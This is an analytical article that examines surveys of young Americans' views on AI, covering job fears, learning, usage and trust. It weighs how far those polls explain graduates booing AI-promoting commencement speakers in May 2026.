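Pollsters have asked most often about work, and a majority of adults under 30 see AI as a threat to their job prospects. Many young people also expect it to make learning harder. About half of Gen Z still use AI every week, probably because it saves them time and they expect to need it. The people who feel most negative about AI tend to be those who never use it.

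### The poll behind "70% of college students"

Hollingsworth and Gecker reported that about 70% of college students see AI as a threat to their job prospects. That figure comes from the Harvard Youth Poll, which Harvard's Institute of Politics (IOP) runs twice a year. For the fall 2025 edition, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 from its probability-based panel between 3 and 7 November, six months before the booing.

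Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) gives the wording and totals for a question about how much of a threat, if any, each of three things posed to respondents' own job prospects.

| Threat to job prospects, ages 18 to 29 | Major | Minor | None | Don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 26% | 33% | 23% | 16% |
| Outsourcing of jobs to other countries | 22% | 26% | 29% | 20% |
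| Immigration | 14% | 17% | 48% | 18% |

Harvard adds the first two columns, so 59% of young adults saw AI as a threat, but fewer than half of those called it a major one. The written summary, Harvard IOP's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), gives no separate figure for students on this question. The 70% presumably comes from more detailed results and also includes minor threats. If students split between "major" and "minor" as young adults overall did, about 31% of them saw a major threat.

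The sample included only 324 students at four-year colleges. If the 70% figure describes them, its margin of error is about seven points. Students were therefore probably more worried than other young adults, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

College students answered much like young adults overall on a related question, about whether AI would create more opportunities for them or take more away. Of the students, 45% expected AI to take away more and 16% expected it to create more, compared with 44% and 14% of all young adults. If the 70% covers the same students, at least a quarter of them saw AI as a threat to their job prospects without expecting it to take away more opportunities than it creates. Many of them may have considered the threat minor.

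Young adults also rarely bring up AI unprompted. When Harvard asked an open-ended question about which national issue concerned them most, only 2% mentioned jobs or unemployment. AI wasn't among the published categories, though some of those had just 1% of the answers. Asked which economic issue they most wanted the government to address, 37% picked inflation and 10% picked jobs. People can fear for their own careers without calling that a national issue, but these answers suggest that AI was one worry among several for most young adults.

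### Did the worry grow in 2026?

Harvard's 2026 polls don't show whether it did, because neither repeated the question.

The spring edition of Harvard IOP's *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2026) ran from 26 March to 3 April and covered politics, war and personal finances rather than AI. By coincidence, it also produced a 70% figure, the share of 342 students at four-year colleges who expected their classmates to find it difficult to get a permanent job. The students were asked to judge by the current state of the economy, and the question didn't mention AI.

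The two figures are easy to mix up. In April, Fortune (2026) correctly credited the AI figure to Harvard's 2025 poll. In June, Fortune (2026) cited an "April survey" in which about 70% of college students "now" saw AI as a threat to their job prospects. This was probably the November figure with the wrong date, which would make an old result look new.

The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 64% of 2,024 young adults in Harvard's fall poll called AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their long-term financial security. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 59%, because the new question was about finances instead of job prospects, and about a "serious" threat instead of any threat. In its spring questions on threats to the country, Harvard counted "somewhat serious" answers as serious. If it did the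 same in the fall, the 64% includes some people with fairly moderate concerns.

*Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that 79% in the fall poll saw rising prices and the cost of living as a serious threat. For the power of large corporations and for trade wars, the figure was 68% each. AI came close behind those two financial worries.

In an October 2025 survey of college students by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, 16% said they had changed their major or field of study because of AI, which is a bigger step than telling a pollster that AI is a threat. Among those studying for a bachelor's degree, 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing, including 13% who had thought about it a great deal. The survey used an opt-in panel and included students up to the age of 59, so it isn't a precise measure of people in their early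 twenties.

### Why fewer young people think it is a good time to find a job

In 2025, 43% of Americans aged 15 to 34 told Gallup that it was a good time to find a job where they lived. CBS News puts the figure for 2022 at 75%. According to Gallup's *Young Americans' Job Market Pessimism Stands Out Globally*, the share fell by 15 points in 2024 and 12 in 2025, so it must have been about 70% in 2023. Most of the fall since 2022 therefore came in 2024 and 2025.

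Gallup says the pessimism about the job market "may partly reflect" anxiety about automation and AI replacing entry-level jobs, but its data don't measure this directly. Optimism fell most among young women, the most educated and people not already working full-time for an employer, and graduates who hadn't yet found full-time work were the most pessimistic. AI might plausibly do these groups' first office jobs, which fits that explanation. But graduates who can't find work would be pessimistic about the job market whatever the reason.

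Other results in the same survey count against AI as the main cause. Young Americans' optimism fell by 33 points between 2007 and 2009, around the global financial crisis, and was lower in the early 2010s than it is now, so a fall this large can happen without AI. In other advanced economies, where young people can use the same chatbots, their optimism held up, averaging 51% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. AI could still explain the difference if American employers adopted it faster or American students heard more predictions of job losses, but Gallup didn't test either possibility.

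Young people's pessimism about finding work partly reflects a national mood. Among Americans aged 35 to 54, the share calling it a good time to find a job fell by 15 points in two years, although among people over 55 it has fallen by only six points since 2023. Fioroni, in *U.S. Worker Thriving Declines as Job Market Pessimism Grows*, describes a separate Gallup survey in which only 28% of US workers of all ages thought it was a good time to find a "quality job" at the end of 2025, down from 70% in mid-2022.

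### Has AI reduced entry-level hiring?

There is some evidence that AI has reduced employment among young workers in particular occupations. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* reports a relative fall of 16% between 2022 and 2025 in the employment of early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and clerical work, while employment of more experienced workers held steady. "Relative" presumably means compared with less exposed jobs, so the number of young software developers needn't have fallen by 16%. The contrast with experienced workers could be due to AI, which may be better at the routine tasks that companies give to beginners. But companies that need to save money also tend to stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which hurts beginners first. Goldman Sachs research cited by CBS News found fewer job openings than before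 the pandemic in occupations where AI is likely to replace people, including proofreading and handling insurance claims.

Economists disagree about how much this matters for the job market as a whole. CBS News reports that they describe AI's effect so far as relatively muted. Pew Research Center cites economists who warn that AI threatens jobs, but also Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, who argued in June 2026 that AI was creating them. Unemployment was 7.6% among people aged 20 to 24 in April, compared with 4.3% overall, and Hollingsworth and Gecker report that the rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 was the highest in a dozen years. AI's effect on those rates is hard to isolate because, as The Star's *Young Americans become more hostile to AI, fearing job losses* (2026) reports, companies adopted AI rapidly just as the economy was weakening. Most likely, AI has taken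 some jobs from beginners in the most exposed occupations, but most of the difficulty graduates face has other causes.

### Will AI make learning harder?

In the Gallup Gen Z survey, 80% of respondents thought it likely that AI would make learning more difficult in the future (34% very likely, 46% somewhat likely). Gallup asked specifically about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster", so the 80% is better evidence of concern about shortcuts than about AI in education generally. A student might well think that a chatbot that writes essays hinders learning but one that explains algebra doesn't.

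In the same survey, 46% agreed that AI can help people learn faster, which makes this reading more plausible. Since 80% and 46% add up to 126%, at least 26% of respondents must have given both answers. They may think AI gets them through today's material more quickly but weakens their study skills.

In Gallup's survey, 42% of respondents said AI would hurt their ability to think carefully about information. This was the most common answer, and Gallup says the share was not significantly different from 2025. Fewer, 38%, said AI would hurt their ability to come up with new ideas. Adults under 30 in Pew Research Center surveys also largely expect AI to make it harder to be creative and to connect with other people, though Gallup didn't ask about the latter.

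Young people's confidence in the benefits of AI has fallen. The share who said AI tools help them finish work faster dropped ten points in a year, to 56%, and the share who said AI speeds up learning dropped seven points. Both drops are larger than the margin of error for the full sample. A majority still said AI saves them time, which is an obvious reason to keep using it.

### What young workers think of AI at work

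Among employed respondents, 48% said the risks of AI in the workforce outweigh the benefits, up from 37% in 2025. The share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 20% to 15%, and the share who thought the two were about equal must have fallen from about 43% to 37%. So roughly half of the 11-point increase came from people who had thought the two were about equal.

Gallup doesn't report how many respondents had jobs. If about 700 did in 2026 and twice as many did in 2025, the margin of error on the 11-point rise is between six and seven points, so the rise is probably not due to chance. But the question was about "the workforce", not the respondent's own workplace. A young nurse who sees no danger to nursing could still say the risks outweigh the benefits because of what AI might do to office workers.

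Most young workers also said they would trust work more if a person did it without AI. In Gallup's poll, 69% chose this option, 28% chose work a person did with AI's help, and almost nobody chose work done by AI alone.

That result seems to conflict with Harvard's finding that 52% of young adults had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to help them complete assignments at work or school. But the questions differed. Gallup made people choose between AI-assisted and unassisted work, and a person can trust both but trust one more. Gallup also asked about work by "someone", while Harvard asked about help with the respondent's own tasks. People may trust themselves to check a chatbot's output but doubt that a colleague would.

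In Harvard's poll, young adults' trust in AI depended heavily on the task. 48% trusted it to teach or tutor them, but only 25% trusted it to give medical advice and 18% to support their mental health. College students trusted AI more for studying than other young adults did, with 63% trusting it with assignments and 63% as a tutor. Students, who are the most likely to see AI as a threat to their careers, are therefore also more likely to find it useful.

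### How much do young people use AI?

In early 2026, 22% of Gen Z used AI daily, 29% weekly, 11% monthly, 20% once every few months and 19% never. The share using it at least weekly was 51%, compared with 47% in 2025, but with samples of this size the difference could be chance.

Gallup contrasts this levelling-off with the workplace, where the share of working hours people spend using generative AI rose from 4.1% to 5.7%. But the 51% is the share of Gen Z who use AI weekly, not the time they spend on it. It wouldn't change if weekly users went from one hour a week to five, so Gen Z could be using AI much more than before.

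Question wording also affects how common AI use appears. In Harvard's November 2025 poll, 35% of people aged 18 to 29 said they "regularly" used platforms such as ChatGPT. Gallup found that 48% of Gen Z adults used AI at least weekly. Some people who open a chatbot once a week probably don't consider themselves regular users, and others may use AI through search engines or phone apps that don't resemble ChatGPT.

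### Why they keep using it

Gallup's report contains no question on why people use AI, so the reasons have to be inferred from answers to other questions. Saving time is one reason, and expecting to need AI later is another. Among Gen Z respondents still at school, 52% agreed that they would need to know how to use AI for college or other classes after high school, and 48% said the same about their future careers.

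Employers give students some grounds for that belief. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) describes an annual survey that a student, Christina Eid, runs at American University's business school. The share of students who said potential employers had asked about their ability to use AI rose from 12% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Eid told Axios that even for people who disagree with AI, "that's where our future is headed". The survey covers only one business school, and other courses may lead to jobs where AI matters less. But Sami Wargo, a digital media graduate from Marquette University, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that many of the job descriptions she saw required applicants to "collaborate with AI".

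Colleges, however, often discourage AI use, so students have a reason to resent AI as well as a reason to use it. Wargo said most of her classes had banned her from using AI. Axios reports that 42% of college students say their institution discourages it in coursework except in a few circumstances, and 11% say their institution prohibits it.

Schools are becoming more permissive. The share of school students who said their school had rules on AI rose from 51% to 74% in a year. Among those whose school had a policy, the share allowed to use AI for schoolwork rose from 55% to 65%. Of all school students, 49% could reach AI tools from a school computer, up from 36%, but only 28% said their school provided such tools for schoolwork. Overall use hardly changed despite the easier access, which suggests that access wasn't the main thing holding young people back.

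### Are the worried people and the users the same people?

Many young people who feel negative about AI still use it, but the most negative mostly avoid it. Gallup published the feelings of daily users and of people who never use AI, and the figures for everyone in between can be calculated from the totals. Overall, 31% of respondents were angry about AI. Daily users were 22% of respondents, and 18% of them were angry, so they account for about 4 of those 31 percentage points. People who never use AI were 19% of respondents, and 59% of them were angry, which accounts for about 11 more. The remaining 16 points or so come from the other 59% of respondents, so about 27% of that group must be angry.

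| AI makes me ... | Daily users | Everyone in between (calculated) | Never use AI | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curious | 69% | About 48% | 28% | 49% |
| Anxious | 28% | About 41% | 60% | 42% |
| Angry | 18% | About 27% | 59% | 31% |
| Excited | 44% | About 20% | 4% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 38% | About 16% | 2% | 18% |

A fifth of Gen Z never uses AI, but this group makes up more than a third of those who are angry about it. Most of these non-users dislike AI, so their behavior is consistent with their views.

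By the same calculation, about 38% of people who use AI at least occasionally feel anxious about it. They may use it because they are anxious, since someone who fears losing out to other applicants has a reason to learn the tools those applicants use. Curiosity is probably another motive, because it is the most common feeling among daily users.

### Does using AI make people hopeful?

Daily users are 22% of the sample, and 38% of them say AI makes them hopeful. These hopeful daily users are about 8% of the sample, which is nearly half of all hopeful respondents (18%). Hopeful people who never use AI are less than 0.5% of the sample.

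As with YouGov's regular users, this doesn't show that using AI makes people hopeful, because people who are already hopeful may be more likely to use it. That explanation also fits better with the 59% of people who never use AI and feel angry about it, since not using a product doesn't usually make people angry about it. Their anger more likely came first, though some may have tried AI once and disliked it.

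Something else could also cause both AI use and optimism about it. Gallup found that school students whose parents often use AI are far more likely to use it themselves, and those parents may pass on their optimism as well as the habit. A person's job or field of study could have a similar effect. A trainee programmer may need AI daily and expect to earn money from it, while an illustrator may neither need it nor expect to earn money from it. Gender probably explains little, because 54% of male and 50% of female respondents use AI at least weekly.

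Over the past year, use of AI was stable, but hope fell by nine points overall and by 11 points among daily users, from 49% to 38%. This counts against the idea that more use would bring more hope. The 11-point fall has a margin of error of about nine points because the sample included so few daily users. However, excitement among daily users also fell by 18 points, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

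Most of the overall nine-point fall in hope came from members of Gen Z who don't use AI daily. If daily users were 22% of Gen Z in both years, their 11-point fall accounts for only about 2.4 of the nine points, and hope among everyone else must have fallen from about 21% to 12%. Frequent use may have helped some people stay hopeful, or daily users may have been more hopeful to begin with.

Even if using AI creates hope and this explains the whole gap between daily users and people who never use it, turning every non-user into a daily user would not fully offset the decline in hope since 2025. If 38% of those new users became hopeful, the hopeful share of Gen Z would rise by about seven points to 25%, still below the 27% of 2025.

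### Is Gallup's advice on structured use justified?

Gallup calls frequency of use the strongest predictor of positive feelings about AI, but it advises employers and educators not to assume that exposure will win people over, and to offer "structured, purposeful" use that builds competence instead. The first part of that advice follows from the fall in hope among daily users.

Gallup's survey can't show that structured lessons or training make people more positive about AI, because it didn't compare people who had them with people who taught themselves. Testing that would mean training a random half of a group and comparing the two halves some months later.

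One reason Gallup gives, that negative feelings are rising "even among frequent users", also conflicts with its own finding that daily users' anger and anxiety were statistically similar to last year's. Daily users' excitement and hope fell, but that doesn't mean they became angrier. Gallup may have counted weekly users as frequent, or its sample of daily users may have been too small to detect an increase of a few points.

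The nearest thing to evidence for structured use comes from school students. While schools were introducing rules and access, the share of students who expected to know how to use AI after high school rose by 12 points, and Gallup suggests that the changes in schools may be part of the reason. But students who are confident in using AI aren't necessarily hopeful about it, since they may still expect it to take their jobs.

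The advice is easier to defend if its purpose is to help people learn, whatever they end up feeling about AI. Gen Z's most common worry in the survey was about AI designed mainly to get tasks done faster. A teacher who has students attempt a problem first and then use AI to find their mistakes would respond directly to that worry. A survey of students' feelings can't measure whether this works, because that depends on what they learn.

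## Do the polls explain why graduates booed?

The polls only partly explain why graduates booed. They make it likely that every large graduation crowd in May included many people who disliked AI, so it isn't surprising that some of them booed. But national averages can't explain why graduates booed at some ceremonies and not others, and several crowds had grievances that no AI poll covers.

Reporters rarely explained how they connected national polls to a particular crowd. Hollingsworth and Gecker wrote that the boos highlighted "a pervasive sense of anxiety" among students, then listed polls. The Star's *Graduates boo commencement speech about AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, more cautiously suggested that the graduates' views "may be in line with" those of many peers. A University World News extract in Information for Practice's *Why we need to heed boos over AI in commencement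 speeches* (2026) went furthest and treated the boos as the judgment of a whole generation.

### From a national sample to one crowd

A poll can explain the booing only if the graduates resembled the people surveyed and the graduates who disliked AI booed for that reason.

Gallup finished its interviews nine weeks before Caulfield's speech, but the delay matters little. Even if anger about AI had kept rising at the previous year's rate, it would have gone up only one or two more percentage points by May. The makeup of the sample matters more, because Gallup surveyed teenagers and adults of every education level and published no separate figures for graduating students or animation majors.

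Still, booing doesn't require widespread anger. About 10,000 students graduated at the University of Arizona ceremony. If 31% of them were angry about AI, as in Gallup's survey, and one in ten of those booed, that would be about 310 people. Gallup's 2025 figure of 22% would have produced 220, which is also enough to interrupt a speech. So the polls make the booing believable, but the past year's rise in anger isn't needed to explain it.

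People also boo more readily once others have started. Alexander Rose Tyson, who graduated in animation and visualisation at Central Florida, said in The Star that no one person began it and that it was "just sort of like a collective, 'This sucks.'" By the time Schmidt spoke a week later, clips of Caulfield's speech had spread on social media, so many people in his audience probably knew that graduates elsewhere had booed. Some of the booing may also have come from families and friends.

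The ceremonies that made the news weren't a random selection either, because a speech that nobody interrupts rarely becomes a story. Schlott (2026), in *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, counted at least 25 graduating classes that heard speeches about AI. News reports describe boos for speakers who promoted it at four universities: Central Florida, Middle Tennessee State, Arizona and Marquette. These numbers don't show how often such speakers were booed, since there may have been other cases and some of the 25 speeches criticised AI. But the selective coverage makes the polls seem to match the crowds better than they do.

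### Did anyone survey the graduates?

No pollster seems to have surveyed any of the crowds that booed. The nearest attempt was an Instagram poll by an Orlando television station, described in News 6's *What made UCF graduates boo a commencement speaker talking AI* (2026). About 88% of respondents chose "get it out of here". Anyone on Instagram could vote, so the result is weak evidence about the graduates.

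Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, did survey a graduating class. It emailed 1,714 seniors and received 680 responses between 3 and 15 May, the period in which Caulfield, Borchetta and Schmidt spoke (Robinson, Kettles and colleagues, 2026, *The Graduating Class of 2026*). Because the Crimson invited the whole class, the main uncertainty is whether the 60% who didn't respond think differently. The respondents roughly matched the class by gender and race.

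More than half of respondents said AI would reduce their job prospects, according to the careers part of the series (Avila Edwards, Hsu and Mete, 2026). The share was about 70% among those going into publishing and media, or into consulting. One in five respondents had changed their career plans because of AI. These graduates have unusually good prospects, since more than half expected to earn over $90,000 in their first year. Graduates of less famous universities may well be more worried.

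*Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026) reports that the comedian drew loud applause at Harvard's Class Day by telling seniors that their mission was to "destroy AI". The applause fits the survey, but students can enjoy a joke without agreeing with it, and Harvard is only one university.

The job site Monster surveyed more than 1,000 recent and soon-to-be graduates nationwide for its *2026 State of the Graduate Report*, and 89% worried that AI could replace entry-level roles, up from 64% a year earlier. A 25-point rise in one year suggests that a change in the sample or the question contributed. Even if the 89% is right, worried graduates were probably a large majority at the ceremonies without booing too.

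### How did the ceremonies differ?

The table compares seven ceremonies where graduates did or didn't protest.

| Ceremony (2026) | Speaker | Reaction | Circumstances besides general opinion of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Central Florida, 8 May | Gloria Caulfield, real estate executive | Boos at praise of AI | Graduates in arts, humanities and communication; earlier praise of Jeff Bezos |
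| Middle Tennessee State University, 9 May | Scott Borchetta, music executive | Boos at remarks on AI in music | He told the crowd to "deal with it" |
| Glendale Community College, mid-May | Tiffany Hernandez, the college's president | Boos when she mentioned an AI name reader | The system had skipped graduates' names |
| University of Arizona, 15 May | Eric Schmidt, former Google chief executive | Boos from the start, louder at mentions of AI | Student groups had called for boos over a lawsuit |
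| Marquette University, May | Chris Duffey of the software company Adobe | Boos from some students | Students had petitioned for another speaker |
| Carnegie Mellon University, May | Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia | No audible pushback | He had met some students that morning |
| Stanford University, 14 June | Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive | A walkout | Protest over Google's contracts; he left AI out |

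Caulfield's speech is the best evidence that a crowd was reacting to AI itself. According to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*, the crowd murmured and then booed at that phrase, and someone yelled that AI sucks. When Caulfield then said that AI had not been a factor in people's lives a few years ago, the crowd cheered. They booed again when she said that AI was now in the palm of their hands. She had already lost some goodwill by praising Bezos, but dislike of her doesn't explain why the same people cheered one sentence and booed the next.

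The audience at Central Florida was probably more hostile to AI than young people in general, because many of the graduates had degrees in film, animation or media production. St. Olaf College's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) found that 48% of humanities students never used generative AI, compared with 21% of those in natural sciences and mathematics. Gallup found that 59% of people who never use AI are angry about it, and its totals imply that about 24% of everyone else is. If both patterns held elsewhere, about 41% of humanities graduates would be angry, compared with 32% of science graduates. This is only a rough illustration, since St. Olaf is a small college in Minnesota.

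Students at Central Florida had also been arguing about AI before Caulfield arrived. In April, a student newspaper covered a dispute over a class called "Art of AI", which some students feared would neglect artistic and technical skills in favor of teaching them to use AI.

Schmidt's reception is harder to interpret because student groups had also called for protests against him over a lawsuit. The boos began as soon as he took the stage and grew louder whenever he mentioned AI, according to Axios' *Grads boo AI at commencement ceremonies* (2026). Before the ceremony, the Arizona Daily Star reported that the groups were asking people to boo Schmidt or turn their backs on him. A former girlfriend and business partner had sued him in November 2025, alleging sexual assault and harassment. His attorney called the claims "false and defamatory", and a judge sent the case to arbitration in March.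 A petition to cancel the speech had more than 1,260 signatures two days before the ceremony.

Some people also shouted "Epstein files!", because Schmidt's name appears in the documents on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Appearing in them doesn't imply wrongdoing, and The Daily Wildcat, the university's student newspaper, found it unclear how much contact the two men had. Given this opposition, Schmidt would probably have been booed even if he hadn't talked about AI. His remarks about AI made the booing louder, but we can't tell from the recordings how many people objected only to AI.

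At Glendale, the college used AI to read out graduates' names, but the system announced some in the wrong order and skipped others. The college later apologised and blamed technical issues. Nobody was praising AI there, and graduates whose names had just been skipped had an obvious reason to boo, whatever they thought of AI in general.

Huang's speech at Carnegie Mellon is the main exception among those that praised AI. He told graduates that it would change every industry and that they shouldn't fear the future, and Axios noted no audible pushback. Carnegie Mellon is known for computer science, so its students may expect to benefit from AI, though computer science students elsewhere are often pessimistic about their careers. Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026) cites data from Handshake, a job platform for students, in which 70% of the class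 of 2026's computer science majors were pessimistic, compared with fewer than half of health majors. Carnegie Mellon's graduates may have better prospects than most, or they may admire Huang.

Stanford's walkout shows how easily a protest against a technology executive can look like a protest against AI. Bove (2026) reports in *Hundreds of Stanford students walked out of their grad ceremony* that the local chapter of Students for Justice in Palestine organised it over Google's work for Israel. Activists had arranged walkouts of similar size in 2024 and 2025, before Pichai was the speaker. AI was relevant, because the contract at issue gives the Israeli military access to AI software and the group's statement mentioned "rapidly expanding AI". But the group objected to what Google sells and to whom, and poll questions about hope or the pace of AI don't measure that.

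### What did graduates tell reporters?

Graduates mentioned work most often. Ethan Lubin, who booed Caulfield and is looking for a job as a video editor, said graduates worried that companies would use AI to replace artists rather than to work alongside them. Madison Fuentes, a creative writing graduate, told News 6 that students accepted that AI exists but objected to its "taking away job opportunities from us". Sami Wargo, who booed at Marquette, had applied for about 30 jobs without success and called the speech a "little dent" in a day that should have been a celebration.

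Some of the artists objected to AI for reasons that had little to do with money. Max Pascual, a fine arts graduate at Central Florida, wrote that people who promote generative AI "do not understand that artists find the labour fulfilling". This objection would have been hard to predict from national polls, since adults under 30 in Pew's survey were almost evenly split on whether chatbots help or hurt their creativity. Not every artist was pessimistic. Modar Kajo, a film graduate, was happy with his chances "for the foreseeable future".

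Olivia Malone, an Arizona graduate who is going to law school, complained to Hollingsworth and Gecker of a double standard on AI. She said students are "discouraged from using it and penalized for using it", then hear a graduation speaker champion it. She also compared Schmidt's speech to a long advertisement for Gemini, Google's chatbot.

Reporters quoted only a few graduates from the ceremonies where there was booing, and presumably chose people who had something to say. So the reasons these graduates gave are better evidence of the range of motives than of how common each motive was.

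### Was it fear about work?

This explanation has the most support from polls, including the Harvard surveys and Quinnipiac's finding that 81% of Gen Z expect fewer jobs. A May survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026) also found that 65% of students think AI is taking away more entry-level opportunities than it adds, and that 56% said AI had made them more pessimistic about the job market.

Graduates could boo AI out of fear even if the threat turns out to be small. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI probably isn't causing the weak job market, because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

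Axios also thought AI wasn't the root cause of graduates' job troubles, but wrote that AI was catching "almost all of the blame, per recent polling". It cited Gallup's polling on excitement, hope and anger, which doesn't measure blame. When CNBC and SurveyMonkey asked workers to name the biggest threat to their job security, 42% said the economy and 17% said AI. Students might answer differently, but "almost all" seems too strong.

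Fear about work doesn't explain why graduates at Carnegie Mellon were quiet, unless they were much less afraid than graduates elsewhere. It also doesn't explain why the crowd at Central Florida booed a speaker for comparing AI to the industrial revolution, since the comparison needn't mean fewer jobs. The graduates may have heard it as a threat, or disliked being told that the change was coming whether they wanted it or not.

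### Did they resent being told that AI is inevitable?

Borchetta and Schmidt both presented AI as something graduates had to accept. Schmidt said AI would shape the world and told graduates that if they were offered a seat on a "rocket ship," they should get on without asking which seat. Graduates at Central Florida cheered for a time before AI, which also fits this explanation.

No pollster seems to have asked how people react to being told that AI is inevitable, so the polls are only indirect evidence of why graduates booed. Majorities say AI is moving too fast, which suggests that many people want more say over its pace. According to NPR, Quinnipiac found that only 5% of Americans feel that people or organisations representing their interests are leading AI's development. In the CNBC survey, 64% of students thought companies should discourage the use of AI in junior jobs. These results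 show discontent with how companies are introducing AI, but someone could hold all of these opinions without booing a speech.

Universities may have added to the resentment. Academic Labor's *Why New College Graduates Keep Booing AI Boosterism and Inevitability Rhetoric* blames them for sending mixed messages by wavering over AI rules while signing partnerships with the companies that sell it. Malone said students at Arizona were penalised for using AI, while Emkay Manfull, a first-year graphic design student at Central Florida, felt the university was pushing her to use it.

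Punishment for unauthorized AI use may be rare. Lemann and Ory (2026), the academics article in the Harvard series, reports that a third of seniors had used AI on an assignment against their instructor's wishes. Of those, 93% said nobody found out and 2.6% faced discipline. Arizona may be stricter, but students who followed the rules could resent the speech even if nobody was caught.

### Is it inconsistent to boo AI and use it?

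In *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*, Rogelberg (2026) called students' attitudes seemingly paradoxical, citing a Gallup and Lumina Foundation survey in which 57% of US college students used AI in their coursework weekly and 20% daily. A Yale Daily News survey of 172 graduating seniors, quoted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), found that 91% had used AI for schoolwork.

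These figures don't show that the people who booed also use AI. In Gallup's survey, anger was most common among people who never use it.

The Crimson's survey is better evidence of mixed feelings, because it asked the same seniors about both use and harm. Lemann and Ory report that 43% said AI had harmed their education and only 11% had never used it, so at least 32% had used AI and also thought it did harm. They may have learned less because of their own use, or other people's use may have made their courses worse.

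Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies students' use of AI, told Rogelberg that the students in Das's research feared AI would weaken their critical thinking but kept using it because they thought falling behind their classmates would be worse. If Das is right, using AI doesn't mean students approve of it, and more use could even increase resentment. But the hope and excitement among daily AI users in Gallup's poll suggest that many frequent users aren't using it because of pressure.

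Students also seem to limit their use of AI. In the CNBC survey, 72% had at some point avoided it over moral, privacy or accuracy concerns, and 36% had avoided it over environmental concerns. Maggie Simmons, who was about to graduate from the University of Denver, told NPR that the environment was one reason she would have booed. The most common polls on young people and AI focus on jobs and learning, so they can easily miss that motive.

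### Would a better speech have helped?

In *The AI Backlash on Campus*, Torres (2026) argues that graduates were reacting to how speakers presented AI rather than rejecting AI itself. Torres cites three speakers who acknowledged the audience's anxiety and won applause: Huang, the congressman Ro Khanna at Suffolk University, and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak at Grand Valley State University.

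But Schmidt, too, told graduates that he understood their fear that "the machines are coming" and "the jobs are evaporating", and the boos continued. At Marquette, Duffey told graduates that only they could decide what should be done with innovation, which is not a demand to submit to it, but Wargo and others still booed. Sympathy alone evidently wasn't enough to prevent the booing, though both men faced organised opposition before they spoke.

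The choice of speaker may have mattered more than the wording. Das said that students hear a "corporate mouthpiece narrative" when technology executives promote AI at graduation. Young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has fallen, which gives this some support. Huang is a counterexample, since he has more to gain from AI than almost anyone.

An experiment could separate students' reactions to a speech about AI from their reactions to the speaker. Researchers could show students recordings of the same speech, telling a random half that the speaker is a technology executive and the other half that she is a professor. They could also vary whether the speech calls AI inevitable, and ask students beforehand about their job prospects and use of AI. However, a student watching alone on a laptop might react less strongly than she would in a stadium.
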